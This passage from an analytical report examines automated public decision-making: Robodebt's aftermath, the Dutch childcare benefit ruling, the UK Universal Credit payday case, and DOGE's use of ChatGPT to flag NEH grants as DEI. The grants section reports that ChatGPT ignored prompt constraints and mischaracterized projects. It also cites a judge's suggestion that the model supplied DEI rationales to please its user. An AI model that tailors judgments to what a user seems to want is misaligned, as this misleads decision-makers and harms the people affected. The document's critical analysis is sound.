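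Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, took the matter to the Federal Court as a test case. In September 2019, while the case was pending, the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. The government conceded in November, a week before the hearing, according to The Canberra Times. On 27 November, in orders that both sides had agreed to, the court stated that the conclusion that Amato owed a debt was "irrational, in the requisite legal sense," Information Age reported.

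The judge never had to decide a contested argument about averaging, and the orders covered only Amato's debt. The government corrected the wider system itself. It stopped raising debts solely from averaged income, and later cancelled the existing ones and repaid what it had collected. Amato's legal argument was much the same as the one that had succeeded before the tribunal for years. But a Federal Court hearing would have been public, and the department could not have dismissed a defeat there by citing tribunal members who disagreed.

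### Compensation and responsibility

A class action began in the same month. The first settlement, approved in June 2021, required the government to pay A$112 million on top of the refunds. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* gives the size of the group as about 648,000 people. The group outnumbered the people with unlawful debts partly because it included people whose debts were based on figures they had supplied themselves.

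The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. These supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. Two group members sought to reopen the settlement, and the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. On 23 June 2026, Beach called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration" and approved the new settlement.

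Most people who repaid money toward an averaged debt can either choose a fixed payment of A$1,750, without proving any loss, or ask for an individual assessment. About 125,000 people have registered, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's page *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026. Payments based on individual assessments should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after averaging ended.

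People who received a Robodebt letter and replied with their own income details get nothing from the settlement if the department based the debt on those details. Beach considers this fair because the department never raised an unlawful debt against them. Five objectors disagreed, and one argued that these people had suffered although they "have done nothing wrong". The settlement compensates people for the unlawful calculation, but not for the work and worry of having to disprove a debt.

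The inquiries into individual officials have also ended. In a sealed chapter of its report, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026. It found that two of them, Wilson and Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet. The other four were cleared, including Morrison. The Royal Commission had found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the need for legislation had disappeared, but that is a less demanding test than corruption. The anti-corruption body did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors, because key admissions made during its investigation are inadmissible in criminal proceedings.

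### Reforms to the tribunal and the missing law on automation

Parliament has since tried to make it harder for an agency to lose appeals repeatedly in private. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, must publish any decision that its president considers to involve a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for government policy. In the 2024 speech on the legislation, Kyrou describes other measures aimed at the same problem. The tribunal can compel a department to attend a hearing. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers and can send an important case to a senior Guidance and Appeals Panel. Most tribunal members must then take the panel's decision into account in similar cases.

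Kyrou would like to think that under these rules the tribunal would have confronted Robodebt no later than Carney's ruling in March 2017. The publication duty alone would have helped, because recipients and their lawyers could have cited earlier rulings. Anything beyond that depends on the tribunal noticing a pattern and its president acting on it. Kyrou also acknowledges that a department could avoid a panel decision by offering to settle the case. An agency that settled with each person who challenged its reading of a rule could keep applying that reading to everyone else.

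The promised law on automated decisions does not yet exist. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework that would give people affected by an automated decision a clear way to seek review. Departments would explain in plain language how the automation works and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. The commission also suggested a body to monitor and audit such systems. Expert access to the business rules would have been especially useful in Robodebt, because anyone who knew how benefits worked could have spotted the division by 26.

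The government accepted the recommendations, at least in principle. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarizes a public consultation that closed in January 2025, when the department was still considering a framework. Eighteen months later, the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing one, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. On 7 September 2026, independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill. It would make transparency, human oversight and review rights mandatory across federal agencies, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*.

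Two narrower measures are further along. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells officials preparing legislation that a system needs express legal authority if it will make administrative decisions itself. This should prompt early discussion of what the system may do, but a statute can authorize automation without specifying how the software should interpret each rule.

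The other measure is a disclosure duty that takes effect on 10 December 2026 and, as MinterEllison notes, covers government agencies as well as companies. Privacy policies will have to describe the kinds of personal information that computer programs use in significant decisions, and the types of decisions they make, according to techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). An agency could comply by disclosing that it uses tax records to identify overpayments, without revealing that it averages the income in them.

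Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, argues that Australian law now handles individual welfare grievances well but reform has not adequately addressed systemic harms. The tribunal changes partly answer that criticism because they allow some rulings to affect more than the person who obtained them. However, someone must still recognize that a wrong result comes from how the rule was interpreted and bring a case about it.

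### The Dutch court that upheld a harsh reading

Appeals in Australia succeeded without changing the wider system, whereas Dutch parents who appealed against demands to repay childcare benefit kept losing. The benefit covered part of the cost of childcare and parents paid the rest. Under what became known as the all-or-nothing approach, the tax office reclaimed the entire benefit from parents who could not show that they had paid their full share.

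Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year. The benefit covers €8,000, and the parent owes the other €2,000 but pays only €1,500. Under the all-or-nothing approach, the parent must repay all €8,000. A proportionate approach would apply the same 80% rate to the €9,500 actually paid, giving a benefit of €7,600 and a repayment of €400.

The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, endorsed the all-or-nothing approach in 2011 and kept to it until October 2019. Van Ettekoven, who headed the court's administrative law division, attributes the original position to the wording of the law and abuse of the benefit at the time. The judges regarded the law as mandatory, so they did not think they could consider whether the result was proportionate. Van Ettekoven accepts that the court kept this position for too long and could have helped correct the system sooner.

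On 23 October 2019, the court reversed a reading of the law that it had treated as compulsory for eight years, and required the tax office to weigh the parent's interests. The court explained in its judgment, which Drahmann and Jongkind (2020) reprint with a commentary, that the many cases brought over the years had shown how severe the financial consequences were. Parliament had not changed the law in the meantime. Ministerie van Financiën's *Toeslagen. Verzamelbesluit Toeslagen* (2019), the finance ministry's decree implementing the change, records the court's view that the tax office had leeway within the existing legal framework.

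The decree, dated 20 December, set out how the tax office would calculate the benefit when a parent had paid only part of the costs. The general correction therefore came less than two months after the court ruled. The Australian department had treated Carney's decisions as one member's opinion, but the Dutch tax office could not do the same with a public judgment from the highest administrative court. However, the court's authority had earlier made the harsh reading harder to contest, because a parent who lost there could not appeal to a higher Dutch court.

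A new reading for future decisions also did not settle what would happen to parents whose cases had already closed. The government had asked an advisory committee how to put things right for one group of these parents. On 24 October 2019, the day after the rulings, the Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen's *interim rapportage* (2019) informed the finance ministry that the rulings seemed to have far-reaching implications for whether the authorities could revise decisions that could no longer be appealed.

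## Universal Credit: pay dates and a fixed monthly calculation

In Britain, too, a court ruling against a benefits calculation left open what would happen to people who had already lost money. The benefit was Universal Credit, a monthly payment that helps people on low incomes, in or out of work, with living costs, children and rent. A computer at the Department for Work and Pensions works out each payment and reduces it by part of the claimant's wages. When a weekend or bank holiday moved someone's payday, the computer could count two salaries in one month and none in the next, and the claimant lost money. The dispute was about which month a salary belonged to. Every figure was accurate, unlike in Robodebt, where averaging had produced earnings that people never had.

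### How a weekend payday costs money

The department calculates Universal Credit over one-month assessment periods. The first starts on the day the person claims, and later ones start on the same day of each month. Employers report wages to the tax authority, HMRC, which passes the figures to the department. Claimants who have children or a limited capability for work may earn a certain amount, the work allowance, before their benefit falls. The computer deducts a percentage of any earnings above that amount from the maximum award.

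The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020) lists the 2018 paydays of someone whose salary is due on the last day of the month and whose assessment periods start on that day. May's salary arrived on Thursday 31 May, the first day of a period. June's was due on Saturday 30 June, so the employer paid it on Friday 29 June, the last day of the same period. The next period, from 30 June to 30 July, contained no salary because July's arrived on the 31st. Four of the year's twelve periods had no salary.

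Suppose a claimant earns £1,200 a month and has a £300 work allowance, a 55% deduction rate and a maximum award of £1,300.

| | One salary in each period | Two salaries, then none |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction, first period | 55% of £900 = £495 | 55% of £2,100 = £1,155 |
| Deduction, second period | £495 | £0 |
| Total deductions | £990 | £1,155 |
| Award, first period | £805 | £145 |
| Award, second period | £805 | £1,300 |
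| Total awards | £1,610 | £1,445 |

The claimant loses £165, which is 55% of one work allowance. The large second payment does not make up for this, because a claimant with no earnings in a period cannot use that period's allowance. The example works only if the maximum award is above £1,155, since a smaller award would reach zero before the computer had taken the full deduction.

When the case began, the deduction rate was 63% and the allowance for a parent receiving help with rent was £192. Each lost allowance therefore cost the parent about £121, or £484 a year if four were lost. This is consistent with the loss of about £500 a year estimated by Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady and one of the claimants. *Fatally upsetting the computer*, a commentary on the case by Meers, gives a loss of £1,168 for four shifted paydays at the 2020 allowance of £292. That figure is the total value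 of the allowances, and the benefit lost would be 63% of it, or about £736.

### Four claimants with no way around the rule

Johnson and three other single mothers brought the case. The swings in their payments caused as much trouble as the overall loss. Claire Woods, who worked three days a week for a county council, received £64.91 for a period with two salaries and £1,281.19 for one with none. Between them, the women fell behind on rent, ran up overdrafts and relied on food banks. Woods turned down a promotion because two payments of the higher salary in one period would have reduced her award to zero.

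Nobody at the Jobcentre had warned them that the date of their claim could affect how much they received. Johnson was told to complete her application there and then. Woods's sister, whose assessment periods began on the 15th, never had the problem.

Even after the women understood the cause, they could not avoid the problem, so they had to contest the rule. Woods closed her claim and opened another, but the department linked the two and kept her old dates. She would have had to stop claiming for more than six months to get new ones. The department suggested asking employers to move the payday. Two of the women tried, but their employers would not run a separate payroll for a few people.

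### Two readings of "based on"

Regulation 54 provides that a person's earned income "in respect of an assessment period" is "to be based on the actual amounts received in that period". The department read this to mean that it must count all earnings received between the first and last days of the period.

Although the women had specialist lawyers, they accepted the department's reading when they began their claims in 2018, and argued that regulations with such results were irrational and discriminatory. At the hearing, the judges themselves asked whether the department had misread its own regulation.

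In January 2019 the Divisional Court (2019), two judges sitting in the High Court, held that the department had misread the regulation. The regulation says that income is to be "based on" the amounts received "in respect of" a period. The court read this to mean that the money received is the starting point, and that the department has to adjust the figure when it plainly does not reflect the pay for that period. The judges thought it would be "odd in the extreme" for someone to lose a month's allowance because two salary payments happened to arrive close together.

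The department appealed, and in June 2020 the Court of Appeal adopted its reading. Lady Justice Rose, who wrote the main judgment, did so "with some reluctance". She gave each disputed phrase a more limited meaning. She reasoned that income is "based on" receipts because another regulation removes items such as work expenses from them, and that the legislation elsewhere uses "in respect of" to mean simply "for".

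She worried more about where the adjustments would stop. Regulation 54 covers every kind of paid work. A salesperson may receive a bonus for six months of sales, and a builder may take one payment up front and another when the job is done. The High Court's reading gave no guidance on which of these payments the department should move to another period.

She also relied on automation. The High Court had said that administrative cost could not change what the words meant. Rose agreed, but said that if the drafters wanted a computer to be able to apply the regulation, a court could consider that purpose when interpreting it. On this reasoning, a plan to automate a rule can help decide what the rule means. Her point about bonuses and builders is stronger, because a human official would also need to know when to adjust.

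### The cost of changing the software

The women still won, with all three appeal judges holding that the department had acted irrationally by refusing to make an exception for shifted paydays. Courts rarely find irrationality, which requires a decision that no reasonable minister could have reached. The department accepted that the effect on the women was arbitrary and did not claim that it served any purpose of the benefit. It argued that other considerations outweighed the harm, especially the need for simple, fixed rules and the difficulty of changing the computer system.

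Neil Couling, the official responsible for Universal Credit, testified that the system had cost £1.3 billion by September 2018 and would need about another £1 billion. He said that allowing the calculator to change assessment periods would require a complete rebuild, costing at least many hundreds of millions of pounds. Debbie McMahon, the head of service design, agreed that the calculator would have to be rebuilt, but put the minimum cost at £7.35 million, not counting savings lost through delay. She said that the problem could not be fixed by an automated change. Staff could instead correct cases by hand, taking about an hour and a half each. One correction for each of the 85,000 people who might be affected would take about 127,500 hours.

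Those costs are real, but claimants' losses were also large. If 85,000 people each lost one £292 allowance in a year, together they would lose about £15.6 million in benefit, more than twice McMahon's minimum.

Rose did not make that comparison. She doubted that the change was so difficult. Weekends and bank holidays are known years ahead, and she could not accept that a program that handled so many family and financial circumstances could not recognize two similar salaries on either side of a shifted payday. The department had already amended the regulations many times without "fatally upsetting the computer". It was also about to move a first group of 10,000 people onto the benefit as a pilot, which is meant to reveal problems while there is time to fix them.

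Bonuses and lump sums had counted against the women on the meaning of regulation 54, but they did not decide this issue in the department's favour. Rose held that those cases might be too hard to solve, but that this was no reason to leave a simpler one unsolved. Lord Justice Underhill accepted that any large benefits system needs fixed rules, and that these will produce some hard results whether or not a computer applies them. He thought this case was different because the problem was common, predictable and severe, and correcting it would not undermine the principle of monthly assessment.

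The judgment also shows how little anyone had considered the problem beforehand. Robodebt's designers had a legal warning about averaging, but Rose found no evidence that officials had told the minister about early paydays. In January 2012 the minister wanted to let people paid monthly align their assessment periods with their payday, but officials rejected the idea after further work. They had also told the minister that the computer might be programmed to flag large changes in earnings for investigation, but the final system had no such feature.

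HMRC's guidance told employers who paid early to report the contractual payday, and one official's evidence seemed to assume that they would. If the women's employers had done so, the problem would not have arisen for anyone whose contractual payday was the last day of the month, though it might have remained for those due their pay on the last working day. Supporters of rules as code want drafters to run test cases while the text can still change, and a single case with a Saturday payday would have exposed the fault.

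### A correction for future months

Three days after the judgment, a minister told the House of Commons that the department did not intend to appeal (*Universal Credit*, 2020). The court had left the choice of remedy to the department, which amended regulation 61 and left regulation 54 unchanged. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020), the amendment lets the department move a monthly salary into a different assessment period where necessary to keep a regular payment cycle, so that only one set of earnings counts in each period.

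The new rule took effect on 16 November 2020. Staff at first made the adjustment by hand, and the system has made it automatically since August 2021, according to *Universal credit, earned income and monthly pay*, a page by Child Poverty Action Group, the charity that represented three of the women. The department had told the courts that an automated correction was impossible, but one was running about fourteen months after the department lost.

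This correction reached even people who had never complained, but it was narrow. As Child Poverty Action Group points out, the regulation says that the department "may" move a payment, and only for people paid monthly. People paid every four weeks will also sometimes have two paydays in one assessment period, because of their pay cycle rather than a weekend. In a later case, *LG v SSWP*, the Upper Tribunal, which hears benefits appeals on points of law, held that counting both payments was lawful for a claimant paid every four weeks.

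Other challenges to the monthly calculation have also failed. Meers describes *Caine*, a High Court case from the same year, in which the formula for housing costs did not reflect a tenant's full rent for the year. The court did not consider this irrational. A claimant who accepts the department's reading and challenges the rule itself has to pass a very demanding test. The women in *Johnson* passed it partly because the department could offer no policy reason for what had happened to them.

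### The months before the correction

The amendment did not cover earlier losses. In December 2020 the Labour MP Jonathan Reynolds asked whether people who had lost money would receive compensation. The department's answer, in UK Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2020), described how it would reallocate earnings "in future".

People who wanted money for earlier months had to challenge the decisions on their own claims. Child Poverty Action Group advised them to request a mandatory reconsideration (the department's internal review) and then appeal. It also published template letters. It understood that tribunals were allowing such appeals, but at least one did not. A hospital records assistant had received no Universal Credit for four assessment periods in 2020 because two salary payments fell in each. In August 2021 the tribunal sympathized with her but dismissed her appeal, reasoning that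 the amendment was not retrospective.

The department accepted that her case matched Johnson's in every material respect, but defended that result by arguing that the court's declaration had no legal effect on decisions made under the old regulations. The Upper Tribunal rejected this argument in February 2023 in *JN v SSWP (UC)* (2023). The judge held that a court's declaration binds the government even if it contains no order to do anything, and that this one covered all four decisions, including two made before the *Johnson* judgment. The department had to decide her entitlement again without using the unlawful method.

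Benefits law contains an "anti-test-case rule", which can prevent a ruling in one person's appeal from helping other people challenge earlier decisions in their own cases. Both sides in *JN* accepted that the rule did not apply, because the women in *Johnson* had brought a judicial review in 2018, which is a direct challenge to the lawfulness of what the department was doing, rather than an appeal.

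Even so, *JN* helps only people who know they lost money and ask for it back. Someone who saw a small payment one month and a large one the next could easily assume the two evened out. The department was better placed to find these people, since it already held the dates and amounts of their salary payments.

### Faults that need a bigger change

Child Poverty Action Group now lists the *Johnson* case as concluded but has continued its work on the benefit's computer system. In *Universal credit and access to justice* (2021), the charity reported that the department had been willing to solve some problems with practical fixes, but that others remained which seemed to need bigger system changes. It also warned that some claimants may not realize anything is wrong and so may miss out on money they are entitled to.

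The charity later published *You Reap What You Code*, a study of how Universal Credit's digital design fits with the rule of law. A parliamentary group met to discuss it in March 2024 (Bingham Centre, 2024).

The fixed monthly assessment period has proved harder to change than the treatment of a salary whose pay date shifts. Child Poverty Action Group's *UC, wages and monthly assessment periods now* cites research by Rita Griffiths, and by Fran Bennett and Jane Millar, to argue that the technical limits of automation still strongly influence policymakers and that the inflexible assessment period narrows their options. *Johnson* is evidence that officials can overstate those limits. Testing the officials' position took more than two years of litigation, and the claimants succeeded on a problem that an exception for one group could solve.

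## The cancelled humanities grants: ChatGPT and the undefined term "DEI"

In April 2025, more than 1,400 scholars, museums, libraries and other recipients of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency that funds research, archives, exhibitions and teaching, received near-identical letters cancelling their awards. The grants were worth over $100 million in all. The letters did not mention that, in many cases, a government employee had asked ChatGPT whether a short description of the project had anything to do with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). A Universal Credit claimant who kept every payslip could eventually work out how the department's computer was treating their wages, but the grant recipients had much less information to work from.

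Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven individual grantees sued, and the litigation revealed the use of ChatGPT. McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled for the grantees on 7 May 2026 in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. Her account draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, much of which the government admitted.

### From a presidential order to a question for ChatGPT

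On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered agencies to end DEI grants "to the maximum extent allowed by law" and to identify grantees that had received money to "provide or advance" DEI. A separate order that day dealt with "gender ideology". In February he gave agency heads 30 days to review their grants in consultation with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), his new cost-cutting unit.

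NEH staff had already started rating each grant awarded since President Biden took office in January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A" for how far it promoted DEI or the other listed subjects. They interpreted "promoting" broadly. According to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), they rated a book about Black and Indigenous farmers in the Midwest "high" because it discusses racial discrimination and the taking of Indigenous land. A historian can discuss discrimination without promoting any program to remedy it, so the staff had made an interpretive choice before anyone used ChatGPT. But their scale at least let them record that some cases were weaker than others.

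Two members of DOGE, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the NEH's leaders on 12 March. Neither had worked in government or reviewed humanities projects before. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "melting pot" and "gay", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The NEH sent the two men its staff's grant ratings the next day. Fox then used ChatGPT on the 1,162 grants that staff had rated N/A, in his words, "to pull out anything related to DEI".

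### A yes-or-no prompt as an interpretive choice

Fox gave ChatGPT each grant's description from the spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" and then giving a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

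Although the prompt contained no definition, its wording still settled a good deal about what would count.

| Source of the test | What connected a project to DEI | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| The President's order to identify grantees | Money to "provide or advance" DEI | On the list or not |
| NEH staff | Promoting DEI | High, medium, low or N/A |
| Fox's prompt | Relating "at all" to DEI | Yes or no |
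| Fox's own understanding, as he later testified | Being about a particular minority group | None written down |

"Relate at all" is by far the broadest of the written tests. A history of segregated schools relates to DEI because DEI programs are partly a response to segregation, but writing that history does not provide or advance such a program. The yes-or-no format left the model no way to indicate that the answer depended on what DEI meant. The result fits what Gur-Arieh and colleagues call ambiguity collapse, though here the person writing the prompt had demanded a single answer. The length limit left room for about twenty words of explanation, too few to define DEI and apply the definition to the project.

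Some of ChatGPT's answers are hard to defend under any definition of DEI. One grant supported a history of how the plastics industry persuaded or forced city officials to rewrite building and waste codes. ChatGPT answered yes, summarized the project in a sentence that mentioned no social group, and added the hashtag "#DEI". A whaling museum had asked for money to design an "inclusive" exhibition around a whale skeleton, and ChatGPT counted that as aligned with DEI principles. It seems to have reacted to the word "inclusive", which the museum probably used to mean that every visitor should enjoy the exhibition.

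ChatGPT gave different answers for two projects about veterans. It answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese Americans who had served in the US armed forces, because the series would recognize Chinese American veterans. It answered no for a project that brought veterans, serving troops and West Texas residents together to read literature about war, because the project "focuses on veterans". McMahon treated the pair as evidence of racial discrimination, since both projects were about military service and only one concerned an ethnic minority.

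The answer about plastics also breaks the prompt's rules. It is well over 120 characters long, and it contains the phrase "this description", which the version of the prompt quoted by the American Council of Learned Societies told ChatGPT to avoid. Either the model didn't follow its instructions or Fox used more than one version of the prompt. Anyone trying to reconstruct the interpretation behind a particular answer would need to know which.

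The plastics answer was a mistake, like Colorado's miscoded Medicaid rules, and better software might have avoided it. A documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black Americans during Reconstruction, raises a different problem. ChatGPT classified it as DEI because the massacre had affected Black civil rights. When lawyers questioned Fox under oath, he agreed, saying the film was "focused on a singular race". Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman at the time, did not think it was DEI. He testified about one of the grants he was shown that he had no basis to conclude the money would advance a social or political viewpoint of the kind he associated with DEI. A more capable model could not have settled that disagreement, because the two men meant different things by DEI.

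Fox combined ChatGPT's answers and the staff's ratings in a single list of 1,057 grants. He marked every grant that staff had flagged as DEI, whether they had rated it high or low, so the list didn't show the different ratings. Neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged about 400 other grants. If those are the ones for which ChatGPT answered no, it answered yes for about 760 of the 1,162, or roughly two-thirds.

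A grant could still be cancelled if ChatGPT answered "no" to whether it was DEI. DOGE presumed that the remaining Biden-era awards were wasteful and cancelled them unless they matched the new administration's priorities. Only about 40 grants survived, many of them for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. Even a grantee who had somehow learned of the DEI label and proved it wrong might therefore have lost the money.

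### Who knew how the grants had been chosen

The spreadsheet that Fox sent McDonald did not show that ChatGPT had written some of the explanations. Its "DEI Rationale" column contained either a note that NEH staff had identified DEI involvement or ChatGPT's answer, copied word for word. McDonald testified that he did not know Fox had used ChatGPT, and that he did not consider it an appropriate way to choose grants for termination.

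McDonald still objected to the explanations. On 1 April 2025 he wrote to Fox that where the stated rationale showed no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding". In the same email, he conceded that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. McDonald had seen the stated reasons, disagreed about what DEI meant and was officially in charge, but he could not get the people making the decision to change it.

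Lawyers showed McDonald more examples at his deposition. One project would have digitized old anatomy books whose paper flaps lift to reveal the organs beneath, keeping the flaps working on screen. ChatGPT's output had described the project as promoting "inclusivity in digitization efforts", and McDonald agreed that this mischaracterized the grant. He also disagreed that digitizing mid-century African American newspapers from California was DEI.

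The grantees got less information than he did. DOGE staff drafted the letters, and Fox sent them over McDonald's typed signature from an address outside the NEH's official system. In the version McMahon reproduces, the letter told recipients that their grants no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities" and that the NEH was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda. It did not mention DEI. It also said their grants failed to comply with the award terms, although DOGE had not checked whether any recipient had broken them. A grantee who took that claim seriously might have gathered receipts and progress reports to rebut it. The letter invited only "urgent questions" and offered no way to appeal.

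The NEH's chief information officer, who had organized the staff ratings, told one grantee that DOGE had cancelled the award and that NEH staff "didn't realize it was happening".

The grantees had no stated reason for their own cases, so they had to infer one. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of one of the lawsuits, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, includes their contention that the government wanted the money for a proposed National Garden of American Heroes. On 20 May 2025, after both lawsuits had begun, DOGE posted on X that it had cancelled the grants and that future ones would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes". The post showed grantees which label the government was using, but not what it meant or how anyone had applied it to their work.

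### How the prompt came to light

The prompt became public because the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make decisions, requires courts to review an agency's action on "the whole record", meaning everything the decision-makers directly or indirectly considered. The government produced 27 documents and represented them as the complete record. All came from the NEH, and they did not cover DOGE's part in the selection, the keyword searches or the use of AI.

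In December 2025 McMahon ruled that this could not be the whole record, because nothing in it from the time explained how the grants were selected. She ordered the government to add to it and allowed the plaintiffs to seek further evidence. About 3,700 more documents followed, and Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald testified. The prompt and its answers had survived in a spreadsheet with a row for each of the 1,162 grants. Some of the officials' messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, had been deleted automatically. McMahon declined to impose sanctions over the messages, partly because the plaintiffs had won without them.

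The plaintiffs described the prompt in a public filing in March 2026, eleven months after the letters went out. Court-ordered disclosure worked, but it depended on well-organized plaintiffs, a judge who doubted the official record, an employee who had saved his spreadsheet, and a law that applies to federal agencies. The customer whose running shoes an AI agent rejected could in theory sue to see the shop's prompt, but few people would do that over a pair of shoes.

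Comparing two rulings in the case gives some idea of how much the evidence mattered. Judge McMahon of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) suspended the cancellations on 25 July 2025 through a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds until a court decides the case. She had not yet heard about ChatGPT's role in the cancellations.

| Claim | July 2025, before the ChatGPT evidence | May 2026, after it |
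|---|---|---|
| The government penalized viewpoints it disliked | Likely to succeed | Succeeded |
| DOGE had no legal authority to cancel grants | Not shown to be likely | Succeeded |
| The government discriminated by race, sex and religion | Not yet raised | Succeeded |
| The cancellations breached the Administrative Procedure Act | Likely to succeed, so far as it rested on the constitutional violation | Not decided |

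The grantees had a strong free-speech case without the prompt, because the President's orders and the scale of the cancellations already pointed to the motive. The new evidence mattered more for the other two successful claims. Emails showing DOGE overruling McDonald were the main evidence on the question of authority. ChatGPT's explanations were central to the discrimination claim, because in hundreds of them it gave a project's connection with a particular race, sex or other protected trait as its reason for answering yes. The plaintiffs could hardly have argued this in detail without seeing those explanations.

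McMahon did not decide the Administrative Procedure Act claim because recent Supreme Court orders had made it uncertain whether her court could hear such claims about grants. The plaintiffs had argued under the act that cancelling grants in bulk, without considering each one, was arbitrary. Of all their claims, this was the most likely to require a ruling on whether ChatGPT's answers were adequate reasons for cancelling them. The act led to the prompt's disclosure, but no court has yet evaluated the prompt under the act.

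### What the court held about the cancellations

On free speech, McMahon held that NEH grants support the grantees' own expression rather than a message from the government. The government has wide freedom to choose its own message, but when it funds private speech, it may not withdraw the money because it dislikes the viewpoint. She found that it had cancelled the grants labelled DEI for that reason. She also found that cancelling grants because they dated from the Biden administration penalized a perceived political association.

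McMahon's equal-protection ruling concerned the use of race, ethnicity, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to cancel. The government argued that it was pursuing merit and cutting waste. McMahon found no evidence that DOGE had compared the merit of any projects, and held that a project is not wasteful just because it concerns Black or Jewish people.

Her third holding was that DOGE had no authority to make the decisions. Congress gave the power to award NEH grants to the agency's chair, with the advice of a council of private citizens, and made any consequences after an award depend on whether the recipient had met the grant's purposes. McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider", but McMahon did not accept this because of his email to Fox. Congress had also instructed the NEH to support work reflecting the culture of minority and tribal communities,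 and to give "particular regard" to underrepresented scholars and institutions. DOGE had treated some of the subjects that the statute favors as disqualifying.

None of these holdings depends on what "DEI" means. The government argued that the court could not treat the grantees as one group, because someone would have to check whether each grant was labelled correctly. McMahon answered that the accuracy of the label "did not matter", since a project lost its funding once it had been labelled. If each grantee had needed to prove that their project was not DEI, the litigation could have turned into more than a thousand separate arguments, as the Robodebt appeals did. Because the grantees challenged the test's validity instead of its meaning, they won one ruling that covered the whole group.

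The drawback is that the ruling gives no guidance on the disagreement between Fox and McDonald. It would also apply to a careful official who read every application and used the same test without software.

### ChatGPT as an "intermediary step"

Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", and government lawyers argued that he had used them only to bring out context and inform the DEI rationale. This argument has some merit in principle, because an official who uses software to sort a long list and then judges each entry personally still makes the decisions.

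McMahon rejected it on the facts. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could identify a grant he had kept after reviewing ChatGPT's rationale and disagreeing with it. In his testimony, Fox had also endorsed several of the classifications. She concluded that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, they become "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

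That conclusion was part of McMahon's reasoning on the constitutional claims, because the government had offered ChatGPT's role as a defense. Her other comments about AI are side remarks. In one, she suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them to please the user. This is plausible, since language models tend to go along with what a user seems to want, but nobody in the case tested it. ChatGPT did not agree every time, since it answered no for the West Texas project. Running the same descriptions through a neutral prompt, or one asking why each project was unrelated to DEI, would have shown how much the wording affected the answers.

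An agency could comply with McMahon's ruling and still leave grantees to discover its prompt through a lawsuit. The ruling does not bar all use of language models in grant review, require prompts to define their terms, or require agencies to tell people when a model has classified their work.

### Money, later grants and the appeals

The judgment applied to every grantee in the case, including those who had never sued. McMahon declared the cancellations void, ordered the government to withdraw the letters and notify all affected recipients, and barred it from cancelling the grants again on the same or substantially similar grounds. This was a broader correction than most Robodebt or Universal Credit claimants obtained from a single ruling.

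A lawyer for the Authors Guild welcomed the decision as reinstating more than $100 million in grants, but McMahon specified that it did not require immediate payment. Claims for money owed under a federal contract generally belong in a different court. According to the Authors Guild, the NEH had refused to release additional funds while the case was pending. Several grantees had taken unpaid leave or turned down other work to complete their projects, and withdrawing the letters does not make up for the year they lost.

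New grants are also a separate matter, because McMahon accepted that an administration may set lawful priorities for future awards and had earlier dismissed the plaintiffs' claims about future funding. Veltman (2026), in *NEH announces $41M in new grants*, described a round of awards announced that July as illustrating the administration's focus on topics such as the country's founding. The preferences behind the cancellations can therefore still influence who gets funded, at a stage where a rejected applicant has no existing award to defend. Veltman's description does not show, however, that the NEH used a prompt or a DEI test to choose the new grants.

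The litigation continued after the judgment. ACLS's *federal judge rules to restore national endowment of the arts funding* (2026) describes the scholarly associations' appeal over the closure of NEH offices and programs, which was set for a hearing on 29 May 2026. The appeal concerns claims McMahon had dismissed and is separate from any government challenge to her ruling on the grants.

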